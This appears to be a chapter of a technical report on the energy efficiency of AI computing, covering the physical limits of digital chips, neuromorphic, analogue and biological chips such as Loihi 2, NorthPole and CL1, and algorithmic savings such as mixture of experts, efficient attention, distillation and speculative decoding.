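**Energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²**

Here *Q* is the energy to switch one transistor, and *N* is the number of transistors switched per operation. *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire, or how much charge it holds per volt, *L* is the average length of a wire and *V* is the voltage. The model assumes one charged wire for each transistor switched. Its ranges for a 4-bit operation are:

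| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 |
| Transistors switched | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The energy per switch starts from Landauer's limit and adds a margin so that heat doesn't flip bits by accident. The lowest estimate for the number of transistors is based on a 4-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors, a tenth of them switching at any one time. The highest estimate allows ten times as many transistors for control and assumes they all switch. The best case for capacitance is optimistic, since the figure for real wires stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022.

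With every quantity at the geometric midpoint of its range, switching the transistors takes about 5 × 10^-17 joules and charging the wires takes about the same. Ho and colleagues then sampled many combinations of values at random, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. If energy rises with the square of the number of bits, that is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

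The estimate is very uncertain. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, and the team summarises the room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times. Starting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038 if they improve by 40% a year, or around 2040 at 34%. Because the improvement compounds, a ceiling five times higher or lower would move those dates by only about five years.

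Progress may slow long before then. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, while voltage falls to 0.6 volts and capacitance stays the same. These are the model's worst-case values for wires. If they are right and each operation charges 300 wires, chips in 2037 would be about 11 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 17% a year from 2022.

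The room left for improvement also depends on the number format. At 16 bits, the B200 is already within a factor of about 130 of the ceiling, but at 4 bits it is still more than 500 times below it. The gap is larger at 4 bits because real chips gain only fourfold from using a quarter of the bits, while the possible gain in the model is sixteenfold.

A larger problem is that the ceiling covers the arithmetic unit but not the external memory. At the 16-bit ceiling, one multiplication and one addition would take about 7 × 10^-15 joules. Fetching one 16-bit weight takes 5.5 × 10^-11 joules at *RPU*'s figure of 3.44 picojoules per bit. A chip would have to use each weight about 8,000 times per fetch before the arithmetic took as much energy as the fetching.

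More efficient arithmetic therefore has limited value unless memory also becomes more efficient. In the earlier example with a hundred users, each token took 0.14 joules. If arithmetic became 100 times more efficient and memory didn't improve, a token would still take 0.04 joules, a gain of only three and a half times. With one user, the energy saving would be about 2%.

The limit on chips' arithmetic efficiency looks high enough for general intelligence, even by the brain's standard. A B200 at peak 4-bit speed is within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain, 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. The highest estimate for the brain under Carlsmith's assumptions, 3,500 trillion, is below the central estimate of the limit for 4-bit chips, 4,700 trillion.

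The ceiling also leaves room for far larger training runs. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the ceiling could perform about 10^35 operations with all the energy the world used in 2021, roughly 10 billion times what it took to train GPT-4. Cost would limit developers much sooner. If chips become much cheaper to make, electricity will account for a larger share of that cost, and the ceiling will limit how far the price of computing can fall.

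The estimate applies only to digital chips that keep memory separate from arithmetic and lose nearly all the energy of each switching operation as heat. Ho and colleagues exclude analogue chips, optical connections, in-memory computing and reversible circuits, which would recover some of that energy.

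## Could chips built more like the brain do better?

Chips built more like the brain can save a lot of energy when they serve one user at a time, because they keep weights close to the circuits that use them. Most of the saving disappears on work that a GPU can do in large batches. The measurements also come mostly from small models, because large ones need far more memory than these chips have.

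Engineers call many brain-like chips neuromorphic, but these chips copy different features of the brain. Spiking chips copy the way neurons signal. Some other designs use ordinary digital numbers and copy only the way the brain keeps memory close to computation. Others do arithmetic with electric currents.

### Chips that wait for spikes

A spiking neuron keeps a running total that changes when a spike arrives and leaks away in between. Suppose a neuron fires when its total reaches 1, and its three inputs have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A spike from the first input raises the total to 0.5, which leaks to 0.45 before a spike from the second raises it to 0.85. The total then leaks to 0.8 before a spike from the third raises it to 1.1. The neuron sends out a spike, and its total returns to zero. This takes three additions and no multiplications, because a spike is either present or absent,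 and the neuron does almost no work when no spikes arrive.

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 spreads this work over 120 cores. As Abreu, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), each core simulates up to 8,192 neurons and keeps their weights in its own memory. The cores send one another only nonzero values. These can be whole numbers as well as simple spikes, so the chip can also run networks that aren't strictly spiking. Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips with room for a billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is about 0.1% of the lowest estimate for the number of synapses in the human brain. SpiNNcloud Systems sells another digital chip for spiking networks, SpiNNaker2.

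How much energy spikes save depends on how rare they are. An ordinary network does one multiplication and one addition per weight. A spiking network does an addition each time the neuron feeding a weight spikes, and it may need many time steps to reach an answer. If it runs for ten steps and neurons spike in a fifth of them, it does two additions per weight and reads each weight twice, so it may save nothing. If neurons spike in one step out of fifty, it does one addition for every five weights. A camera that sends only the pixels that change suits these chips well, because a still scene produces almost no spikes.

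A GPU gains little from spikes being rare. *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU gets its speed from many circuits doing the same thing at once, which irregular spikes disrupt. Fetching one weight for one spike also brings a whole block of neighbouring weights from memory. A spiking network that needs less arithmetic in theory can therefore lose that advantage on ordinary hardware.

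Spikes also complicate training. A training program has to calculate how a small change in a weight would change the output, but a small change usually leaves a spike as it was or makes it appear or vanish. Developers get around this with surrogate gradients. The network still spikes when it runs, but the training program calculates the weight adjustments as if each neuron's output rose smoothly with its input.

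By their listed figures, spiking chips are only modestly more efficient than GPUs. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per joule, SpiNNaker2 at 6.4 trillion and Nvidia's H100 at 5.65 trillion. The H100 figure is based on twice the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI gives, probably because it includes operations that the chip can skip when weights are zero. Without those operations, it would be about 2.8 trillion. But Nvidia's B200 reaches 9 trillion with 4-bit numbers, so Loihi 2 is less than twice as efficient as the B200.

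### What Loihi 2 has saved

Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. The model's weights, like BitNet's, take only three values. At each step it updates a memory of fixed size instead of looking back over all the earlier tokens, as a standard language model does, so its energy per token doesn't rise as the text gets longer.

The team estimated that Loihi 2 would write 41.5 tokens a second and use 0.405 joules for each. Two standard models of similar size, running on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano board, wrote 13 to 15 tokens a second and used 0.72 to 1.2 joules for each. By that estimate, Loihi 2 would be about three times as fast and use roughly a third to just over half as much energy per token.

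The Jetson was a reasonable machine to compare with Loihi 2, but the two tests were not closely matched. The Jetson ran different models with 16-bit numbers, and Loihi 2's figures are estimates from an unfinished implementation. The Loihi 2 model also scored lower, averaging 39.6 on six language tests compared with 51.1 for one of the Jetson models. Training probably explains most of that gap, because a standard model closer to Loihi 2's in size and training scored 41.1. All of these models are far smaller and less capable than leading chatbots.

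By the same team's figures, which chip uses less energy depends on the kind of work. When generating text for one user with the 370-million-weight model, the H100 used about 10 joules per token, 25 times as much as Loihi 2. When processing a 16,000-token text, it used 0.0009 joules per token, about a quarter of Loihi 2's 0.0037. The H100's energy per token fell by a factor of about 11,000 when it had enough tokens to process together.

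Qwen 3 32B has 86 times as many weights as Loihi 2's model, but on a shared B200 it used 0.15 joules per token, less than half of what Loihi 2 would use to write one. A data centre with many users therefore has little reason to switch to Loihi 2, though a device with one user can't run a B200 that efficiently.

Sound processing suits Loihi 2 better, because the data arrives in a steady stream and the network can be small. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) reports that Loihi 2 used 1,128 microjoules (millionths of a joule) per step to remove noise from audio. A Jetson used 32 times as much (36,528 microjoules) when it handled one step at a time, and 3.3 times as much (3,720 microjoules) when it handled ten together.

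Neither factor comes from an entirely fair comparison. The steps are 8 milliseconds apart, so collecting ten of them would delay live sound by about 80 milliseconds, too long for some uses. But the Jetson used 32-bit numbers while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights, and a better program for the Jetson could narrow both gaps.

*Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) found the same dependence on batching with a small network that recognises spoken digits. On the Jetson, larger batches cut the energy per sample by up to a factor of 20 but made each answer slower. With one sample at a time, the Jetson spent much of its time starting each step of the program, and the network was too small to keep its circuits busy. A neuromorphic chip's large advantage over a GPU on a tiny network may therefore be weak evidence of how it would compare on a network big enough to keep the GPU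 busy.

Katti and colleagues make a much larger claim for spiking language models. They cite work by Izhikevich, the neuroscientist who simulated a brain-sized network, that imitates standard models with spikes and look-up tables, and they report a 10,000-fold reduction in computational resources. A working chip wouldn't necessarily use 10,000 times less energy, because each look-up also requires reading memory, which takes energy.

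### Digital memory beside the arithmetic

IBM's NorthPole multiplies ordinary 8-bit, 4-bit or 2-bit numbers instead of using spikes. Each of its 256 cores has its own memory for weights, and the chip has no external memory. Its memory design resembles that of the Groq and Cerebras chips.

*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes running an 8-billion-weight language model on 84 cards, each with one NorthPole chip. The cards work like a production line. Each card receives the intermediate results for one token, applies its share of the model's weights and passes the new results to the next card. The weights stay on the chips, and the results are small enough to travel over ordinary computer connections.

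The system served 28 users at once and produced a token for each every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 10,300 tokens a second in total. It drew 10 kilowatts, or about one joule per token. One reason this figure is high is that the servers holding the cards would draw 3.7 of those kilowatts even when idle. Another is that a user's next token can't start until the previous one is finished. Each user can therefore occupy only one of the production line's 81 stages at a time, so 28 users keep at most about a third of them busy. More users would help, but the chips have no room for the saved results of more conversations.

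DeBole and colleagues don't compare this system with a GPU. With 4-bit weights, the model takes up 4 gigabytes, which an H100 could read in 1.2 milliseconds. If one H100 running at its rated 700 watts matched the whole system's speed, it would use only 0.07 joules per token, not counting the rest of the server. Real programs usually fall well short of such limits, but the calculation gives no reason to assume that NorthPole saves energy here.

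In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Modha, 2024), IBM reports that its NorthPole chip, running a 3-billion-weight model, was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as one GPU when both had to respond very quickly. It also had 46.9 times lower latency than another GPU in a comparison that put energy efficiency first. Because the two GPUs were different, these figures don't show that NorthPole beat either of them by both margins. The first comparison is fair for someone who needs very fast answers, but a GPU that has to answer so quickly can't use the large batches that make it efficient.

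In that test, 16 NorthPole cards drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens a second, or 0.024 joules per token for the cards alone. That is about 4 picojoules per operation, compared with 2.4 for the B200 running Qwen with large batches. NorthPole used less than twice as much energy per operation as the B200, even though it ran without large batches and was made with much older manufacturing technology.

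Image recognition offers a better-matched comparison. The Next Platform reports that NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100. The two chips are similar in area, transistor count and manufacturing process, so most of the gain probably comes from the design. But the V100 was six years old when IBM published its first NorthPole results in 2023, and NorthPole's memory can hold image-recognition networks but not a large general model.

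### Computing with currents

An analogue in-memory chip goes further and uses the memory cells themselves to multiply. Each cell is an adjustable resistor whose conductance, or how easily it lets current through, represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows of a grid of cells and reads the outputs as currents at the bottom of each column.

The current through a cell is its voltage times its conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents that flow into a column's wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law). The grid below multiplies two inputs, 0.2 and 0.1 volts, by four weights. Conductances are in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamps (µA).

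| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 3 µS × 0.2 = 0.6 µA | 2 µS × 0.2 = 0.4 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 1 µS × 0.1 = 0.1 µA | 4 µS × 0.1 = 0.4 µA |
| Output | 0.7 µA | 0.8 µA |

The grid does all four multiplications and both additions at once. Conductance can't be negative, so the chip represents a negative weight with two cells and subtracts one's current from the other's. The cells in this example draw 0.25 microwatts in total. If the chip needs 10 nanoseconds to read the outputs, each multiplication uses about 0.0006 picojoules, roughly 2,000 times less than a multiplication and addition on an A100.

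Converting signals between the grid and the rest of the chip can use up most of that saving. The rest of the chip is digital, so it has to convert the inputs to voltages and the output currents back to numbers. If each output conversion takes 1 picojoule, the two conversions in the two-by-two grid add 0.5 picojoules to each of its four multiplications, about 800 times what the cells use. With 256 rows, each conversion covers 256 multiplications and adds only 0.004 picojoules to each. But a column's total then varies over a much wider range, so a converter with the same number of bits loses more detail.

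Noise and drift also cause errors. If the 4 µS cell drifts to 3.8 µS, the second output falls from 0.80 to 0.78. If every cell drifted down by 5%, the chip could correct the error by scaling up the outputs, but cells drift by different amounts and no two chips are identical. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach of training the network on a digital model of the device and then copying the weights across. The copy may work badly if the model leaves out some of the device's noise or flaws, so engineers usually have to calibrate the copy to each chip. Calibration takes away some of the benefit of being able to copy a trained network easily.

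IBM's HERMES research chip stores weights in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallised. Katti and colleagues put it at 9.76 trillion operations per joule in its less precise mode and 2.48 trillion in its more precise one, close to the B200's 9 trillion at 4 bits and 2.2 trillion at 16 bits. The result is more impressive because HERMES uses an older manufacturing process, but so far its analogue arithmetic has been little more efficient than a good digital chip's.

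Researchers disagree about what holds these chips back. Olin-Ammentorp thinks the chips can succeed only if they avoid most of the energy used in conversion, perhaps by staying analogue from one layer to the next or by encoding numbers in the timing of pulses. Katti and colleagues consider conversion a secondary problem for chips like HERMES and blame variation in the memory cells and the small number of weights that fit on a chip. Both may be right, since conversion determines how much energy a chip saves and the number of weights determines which models can run on it.

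### Light, heat and living neurons

Photonic chips use light to carry numbers. The chip sets the brightness of a beam to represent an input, dims it to multiply by a weight and adds several beams at a detector. Light can do this very quickly, but the chip still has to convert electrical signals to light and back, and it needs somewhere to store the weights.

Thermodynamic computing uses the tendency of physical systems to settle into low-energy states. Engineers connect the parts so that the lowest-energy state represents the answer to a problem, then let the system settle. Fischer and colleagues point out that digital circuits spend energy keeping heat from disturbing their zeros and ones, while thermodynamic systems can use these disturbances. The approach suits some optimisation problems, but it isn't obvious how to turn the work of a large language model into one.

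The Australian company Cortical Labs uses real neurons. In its CL1 unit, they are grown from human stem cells on a chip with 60 electrodes, which stimulate the cells and record their spikes. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), neurons steered a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The electrodes gave one signal if the smell of food was strongest ahead, another if it was strongest to the left, and a third if it was strongest to the right or behind. Activity in three regions of the culture determined whether the agent moved forward, turned left or turned right.

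The researchers tested about 1,300 ways of encoding the signals over 4,000 hours. With the best settings, the neurons' choice matched the signal 39% of the time in the first episode and 53% in the fifth, while chance would give 33%. A dish without cells stayed near 10%. An artificial network needed at least four times as many episodes to match the neurons' score. The comparison is fair in that both learners got the same amount of experience, but the artificial network had just eight hidden units and would use very little energy, so the result is only about sample efficiency. The task is also very different from running a general model.

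The power measurements don't show that the CL1 saves energy either. Over two days, 67 CL1 units drew a median of 22.7 watts each, slightly more than a human brain. A CL1 chip starts with up to 200,000 neurons, so a unit uses about half a million times as much power per neuron as the brain. Nearly all of that power presumably goes to the electronics and to keeping the cells alive. With a larger culture, the same power could be spread over more neurons, but they would need a way to be fed and far more electrodes to communicate with them.

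### How large a gain is plausible?

A gain of 10 to 100 times is plausible for a machine that serves one user. The estimate rests mainly on how much energy conventional chips use to fetch weights. In the earlier formula, *k* is the energy that all *b* users share in each step, mainly for fetching weights, and *m* is the energy for each user's own token. If a new design eliminated *k* and left *m* unchanged, the gain would be:

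**Greatest gain = (m + k/b) ÷ m = 1 + k/(m × b)**

For the 70-billion-weight model, *k* was 3.9 joules and *m* was 0.1. The greatest possible gain is therefore 40 times with one user, about 5 with ten and only 1.4 with a hundred. A real chip would still need some energy to read its local memory. If that took a tenth of the energy now used to fetch the weights, the gain for one user would be about 8 times. A gain of 100 times for one user would require eliminating the fetching and cutting the energy of arithmetic by more than half, which analogue chips might do.

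The measured advantages fit this pattern. Loihi 2's advantage of 2 to 3 times on language and 3 to 32 times on audio, and NorthPole's advantage of 73 times, all come from tests with one user or a need for very fast answers. A data centre that can serve hundreds of people together already gets most of the efficiency gain by handling their requests in large batches. It would benefit more from these chips if users needed answers too quickly for it to use large batches.

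Even a tenfold gain, the low end of the range, would matter for robots. The robot that drained its battery in 32 minutes by querying a 12-billion-weight model every ten seconds could run for more than five hours, if its motors had their own supply.

### Too little memory

A robot could not practically run the 12-billion-weight model on NorthPole chips. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 6 gigabytes, and each chip has 192 megabytes of memory in its cores. The robot would need at least 32 chips, which together would draw about 1.3 kilowatts when busy and drain its battery in a little over two minutes.

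Larger models make the problem worse. DeBole and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b would need 440 NorthPole cards in 28 servers. At 4 bits each, 120 billion weights take up 60 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a single H100. Olin-Ammentorp's lowest estimate for the brain is 59 terabytes, which would take about 300,000 NorthPole chips to store.

Better manufacturing is unlikely to solve this soon. These chips mostly use the same fast but bulky memory as a GPU's cache, and its cells have almost stopped shrinking. Olin-Ammentorp therefore argues that neuromorphic engineers should focus less on more efficient arithmetic, which chip companies already work hard on, and more on cheap, dense memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic.

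His most practical suggestion is flash, the memory used in phones and memory cards. Manufacturers can stack flash cells in many layers, and the cells keep their contents without power. Each cell wears out after being rewritten a limited number of times, but that matters little for weights that rarely change. A machine could keep its general knowledge in flash and its recent experience in a smaller amount of more durable memory. If that worked at scale, it would help a robot far more than another tenfold improvement in multiplication.

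### The hardware lottery

Supporters of brain-like chips can reply that the comparison was unfair. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Olin-Ammentorp applies this to neural networks and graphics chips (GPUs). These chips were already good at doing many simple calculations at once, so methods that needed such calculations did well. Chip companies then improved their products for those methods, while spiking networks had no such help.

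Software makes the difference larger. To run their model on Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code and find whole-number substitutes for two standard functions. The Jetson didn't support the software their model was written for, so they compared Loihi 2 with different models on that board. Katti and colleagues think a lack of software, training methods and suitable tasks now limits digital spiking chips more than the hardware does.

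The hardware lottery may be why a good idea is neglected, but it isn't evidence that a particular neglected idea is good. Abreu and colleagues' test provides some evidence, because they chose a model to suit the chip. They found a roughly twofold saving, using unfinished software and a weaker model. Better software may well increase the saving, but conventional chips are also improving and have already adopted some of the same ideas, such as low-precision numbers and circuits that skip zeros.

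Katti and colleagues don't expect neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs in data centres soon. They see a better opportunity in small devices that must respond immediately, and cite an insect-sized drone that an earlier Loihi chip steered using the drone's camera. Such a device could succeed commercially without coming close to general intelligence.

### Learning on the chip

Most of these chips can only run a network that has already been trained on a GPU. To adapt the 8-billion-weight model to NorthPole's 4-bit weights, DeBole and colleagues had to retrain it for up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs. Even a perfect chip of this kind would barely change the energy needed to learn a skill.

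Loihi and SpiNNaker can change their weights as they run, and Olin-Ammentorp considers learning on the chip the other major potential benefit. The standard training method must store a network's intermediate results and send errors back through every layer, which requires moving a lot of data. A synapse that adjusted itself using only signals that reach it directly would avoid most of that movement. Some analogue circuits could help by directly measuring how a small change at the output relates to a change at the input.

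But no local learning rule yet trains a large language model as well as the standard method. Flash memory is dense, but it would wear out if the machine constantly changed the weights stored in it. A machine that learns while in use would probably need both dense memory and memory that can withstand frequent rewriting, as well as a way to decide which experiences to keep.

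## How much can better algorithms save?

Better algorithms have recently cut the cost of a given task by an estimated factor of two to three a year, compared with about 1.4 for better chips. But developers have used much of the saving for longer reasoning and harder problems, so the best models often cost more per task than their predecessors did.

### Using part of the network at a time

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest part of each layer with many smaller blocks, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run.

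OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in each layer and runs four of them per token. It has about 117 billion weights, but only about 5.1 billion are active for any one token. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight:

**Operations per token ≈ 2 × active weights = 2 × 5.1 billion ≈ 10 billion**

**Memory = total weights × bytes per weight = 117 billion × 0.5 ≈ 59 gigabytes**

A dense model of the same size would need the same memory and 23 times as many operations. The energy saving can be much smaller, depending on how many users share the chip. The table uses the earlier figures of 6.9 picojoules per bit read from memory and 0.7 picojoules per operation, and assumes that tokens are assigned to experts uniformly at random.

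| Users served together | Joules per token, gpt-oss-120b | Joules per token, dense model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 3.4 | 23 times |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5 times |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.16 | 22 times |

With one user, the chip reads only the active weights. With a hundred users, their tokens together need about 96% of the experts, so the chip reads nearly the whole model but uses each expert for only about three tokens per read. An H100 needs to use each weight about 300 times per read to keep its arithmetic units busy, which would take about 9,600 users. Companies that run these models therefore spread the experts over many chips and combine requests from many people.

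The comparison also overstates the advantage of mixture of experts, because an equally well-trained dense model with 117 billion weights would probably be more capable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that mixture of experts makes training only about twice as efficient.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) compares what open models cost to run on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Mixture-of-experts models were usually cheapest for high scores, while dense models were cheaper for the lowest scores. The paper suggests that an expert stops being useful below a certain size. But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may account for part of their advantage.

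For a robot with one user, a mixture of experts saves a lot of energy but no memory. The robot would still have to hold all 59 gigabytes of weights in memory, even though it would use only 2.6 gigabytes of them at a time.

### Looking back over a long text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. For each token, every layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the new token's query with the key of every earlier token, then averages the values, giving more weight to the tokens whose keys match best. For example, the query for "she" may match the key of a woman's name several sentences earlier, so that name's value counts heavily in the average.

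The thousandth token needs about a thousand comparisons, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2. Doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. In the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, attending to one earlier token takes about 2.6 million operations across all the layers, while applying the weights takes 140 billion per token. Attention adds about 1% to the work of reading 1,000 tokens. It nearly doubles the work for 100,000 tokens and multiplies it by ten for a million.

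Memory becomes a problem sooner. The keys and values of earlier tokens are the saved results that limited batch sizes in the earlier examples. Their size is:

**Bytes per token = 2 × layers × sets of keys and values per layer × numbers per key × bytes per number**

Each of the 70-billion-weight model's 80 layers has 64 sets of queries, called heads, used to find different things in the text. If every head had its own keys and values, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers, a token would take up 2.6 megabytes. In most models, several heads share one set of keys and values. With eight sets per layer, a token takes up 0.33 megabytes and a 100,000-token history takes up 33 gigabytes. The 10 gigabytes that this model leaves free on an H100 would hold about 30,000 tokens, or 300 each for a hundred users.

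The chip has to read 33 gigabytes of stored history for every new token, which takes 1.8 joules. Batching doesn't reduce this, because each user has a different history. In a batch of a hundred users, a token that would otherwise take 0.14 joules takes about 1.9 joules after a history that long, which is one reason agents use so much energy.

Developers have several ways to reduce the memory and computation that attention requires. In gpt-oss-120b, half the layers attend to only the last 128 tokens. Together with the model's smaller keys, this reduces the saved results for 100,000 tokens to 3.7 gigabytes. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses the saved results instead. Its V3 model stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, from which it can reconstruct keys and values that would otherwise take up about 33,000 numbers. Its later V3.2 model uses sparse attention, in which a scoring step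 that needs little computation selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens and the model applies full attention only to those. For the last token of a 100,000-token text, this means about 49 times fewer full comparisons, though the model still has to store results for all the earlier tokens.

Linear attention keeps the memory from growing by adding each new key and value to a table of fixed size. A query then retrieves a mixture of the stored values. Suppose a model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under the key (0, 1). Given the query (1, 0), the model multiplies each value by how well its key matches the query and adds the results, which gives 5 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 5, the right answer. If the model then stores 9 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns 5 + 9 × 0.6 = 10.4, because the new key overlaps with the first.

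In linear attention, a table of 128 by 128 numbers takes as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens and doesn't grow with the text, so it saves a lot of memory on long texts. But it can keep only 128 keys fully separate, and models that rely on it tend to be worse at recalling exact details. Many designs therefore combine linear attention layers with a few layers of full attention.

### Training a small model to imitate a large one

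In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Ordinary text shows only which word came next. A teacher gives a probability for every possible word, which tells the student more. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%, so the student learns the answer and also which mistake is most plausible. Training reduces the following quantity, summed over all possible next tokens:

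**Mismatch = sum of p × log(p ÷ q)**

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. The mismatch is zero when *p* and *q* are equal for every token. Developers can also have the teacher write full answers and train the student on them as ordinary text.

Replacing a 70-billion-weight teacher with an 8-billion-weight student cuts the work per token from 140 billion operations to 16 billion. If the teacher generates 10 billion tokens to train an existing 8-billion-weight model, generating them takes 1.4 × 10^21 operations. Training the student on them takes about 5 × 10^20 more, because training needs roughly six operations per weight for each token instead of two. The student would save as much computation as these two steps used after generating about 15 billion tokens, which would take about two weeks in a service that generates a billion tokens a day.

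A student model usually does best on the kind of work its training covered, and it can store fewer rarely used facts than its teacher. Distillation also requires a capable teacher, so it reduces the computation needed to use an existing ability but not the computation needed to develop that ability in the first place.

### Drafting with a small model and checking with a large one

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation without changing the large model. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it does when reading a prompt. The algorithm keeps a drafted token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. If the large model gives the token half the small model's probability, the algorithm keeps it half the time. At the first rejection, it substitutes a token chosen so that the final text follows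 the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone.

If each drafted token has a probability *a* of passing and the small model drafts *d* tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is:

**(1 − a^(d+1)) ÷ (1 − a)**

If the draft model proposes four tokens and each has an 80% chance of passing, the large model produces an average of 3.4 tokens each time it reads its weights. For the 70-billion-weight model serving one user, with a one-billion-weight draft model, this cuts the energy per token from 4 joules to about 1.4.

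With a hundred users, speculative decoding raises the energy per token by about a sixth, because reading the weights already takes very little energy per user and the large model does arithmetic on drafted tokens that it later rejects. Speculative decoding increases the number of operations per task, so it saves energy only by reducing the energy per operation. That makes it useful for a robot or a home computer, but in a busy data centre its main benefit is speed.

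### How fast have algorithms improved?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less computation developers need each year to train a model to a given level of performance. The best-known estimate, from Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the computation needed fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, or about 22,000-fold in total. This estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

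Two later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the decline at about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50 times. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates 16 to 60 times a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

The first of these begins by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then assumes:

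**Capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b**

The number *k* measures how much capability rises with computation, and *b* measures how good the algorithms are. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share training methods. Their estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

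Because *k* is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated yearly gain. The team estimated a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain from Llama 2, but a *k* of 0.12 and a twentyfold gain from Llama 3.1. The team couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different and had no strong reason to leave it out.

MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it covers 2023 to 2025, tracks the models that needed the least computation for their capability, and includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. When Ho and colleagues likewise looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from 6 to 9. Catching up may be easier than reaching a capability first, since later developers can copy methods and learn from stronger models' outputs.

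MIRI's figure may also be too high as a measure of efficiency. Newer models may score well because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks or because test questions leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also do more computation when they run, so part of their gain comes from shifting work from training to inference.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the gain may come from better training data, so "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for much of it. It adds that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. All the estimates mentioned here measure how much less computation is needed to reach a capability, not how many fewer examples.

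### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that small laboratories and large companies don't gain equally from better algorithms, although all these estimates give one yearly rate for both. They trained small language models, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9, because some of them solved the same problems.

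The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), with the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

A saving that grows with scale can become very large. If a new design saves a factor of 5 in a small experiment and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, it reaches a factor of 320 after six such increases. Gundlach and colleagues similarly extended their measurements to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and could account for a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement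 they give for hardware over ten years.

Another gain that depends on scale came from balancing model size against data. Influential advice from 2020 led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Research in 2022 found that model size and training data should grow together, and the team estimates that this change cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale.

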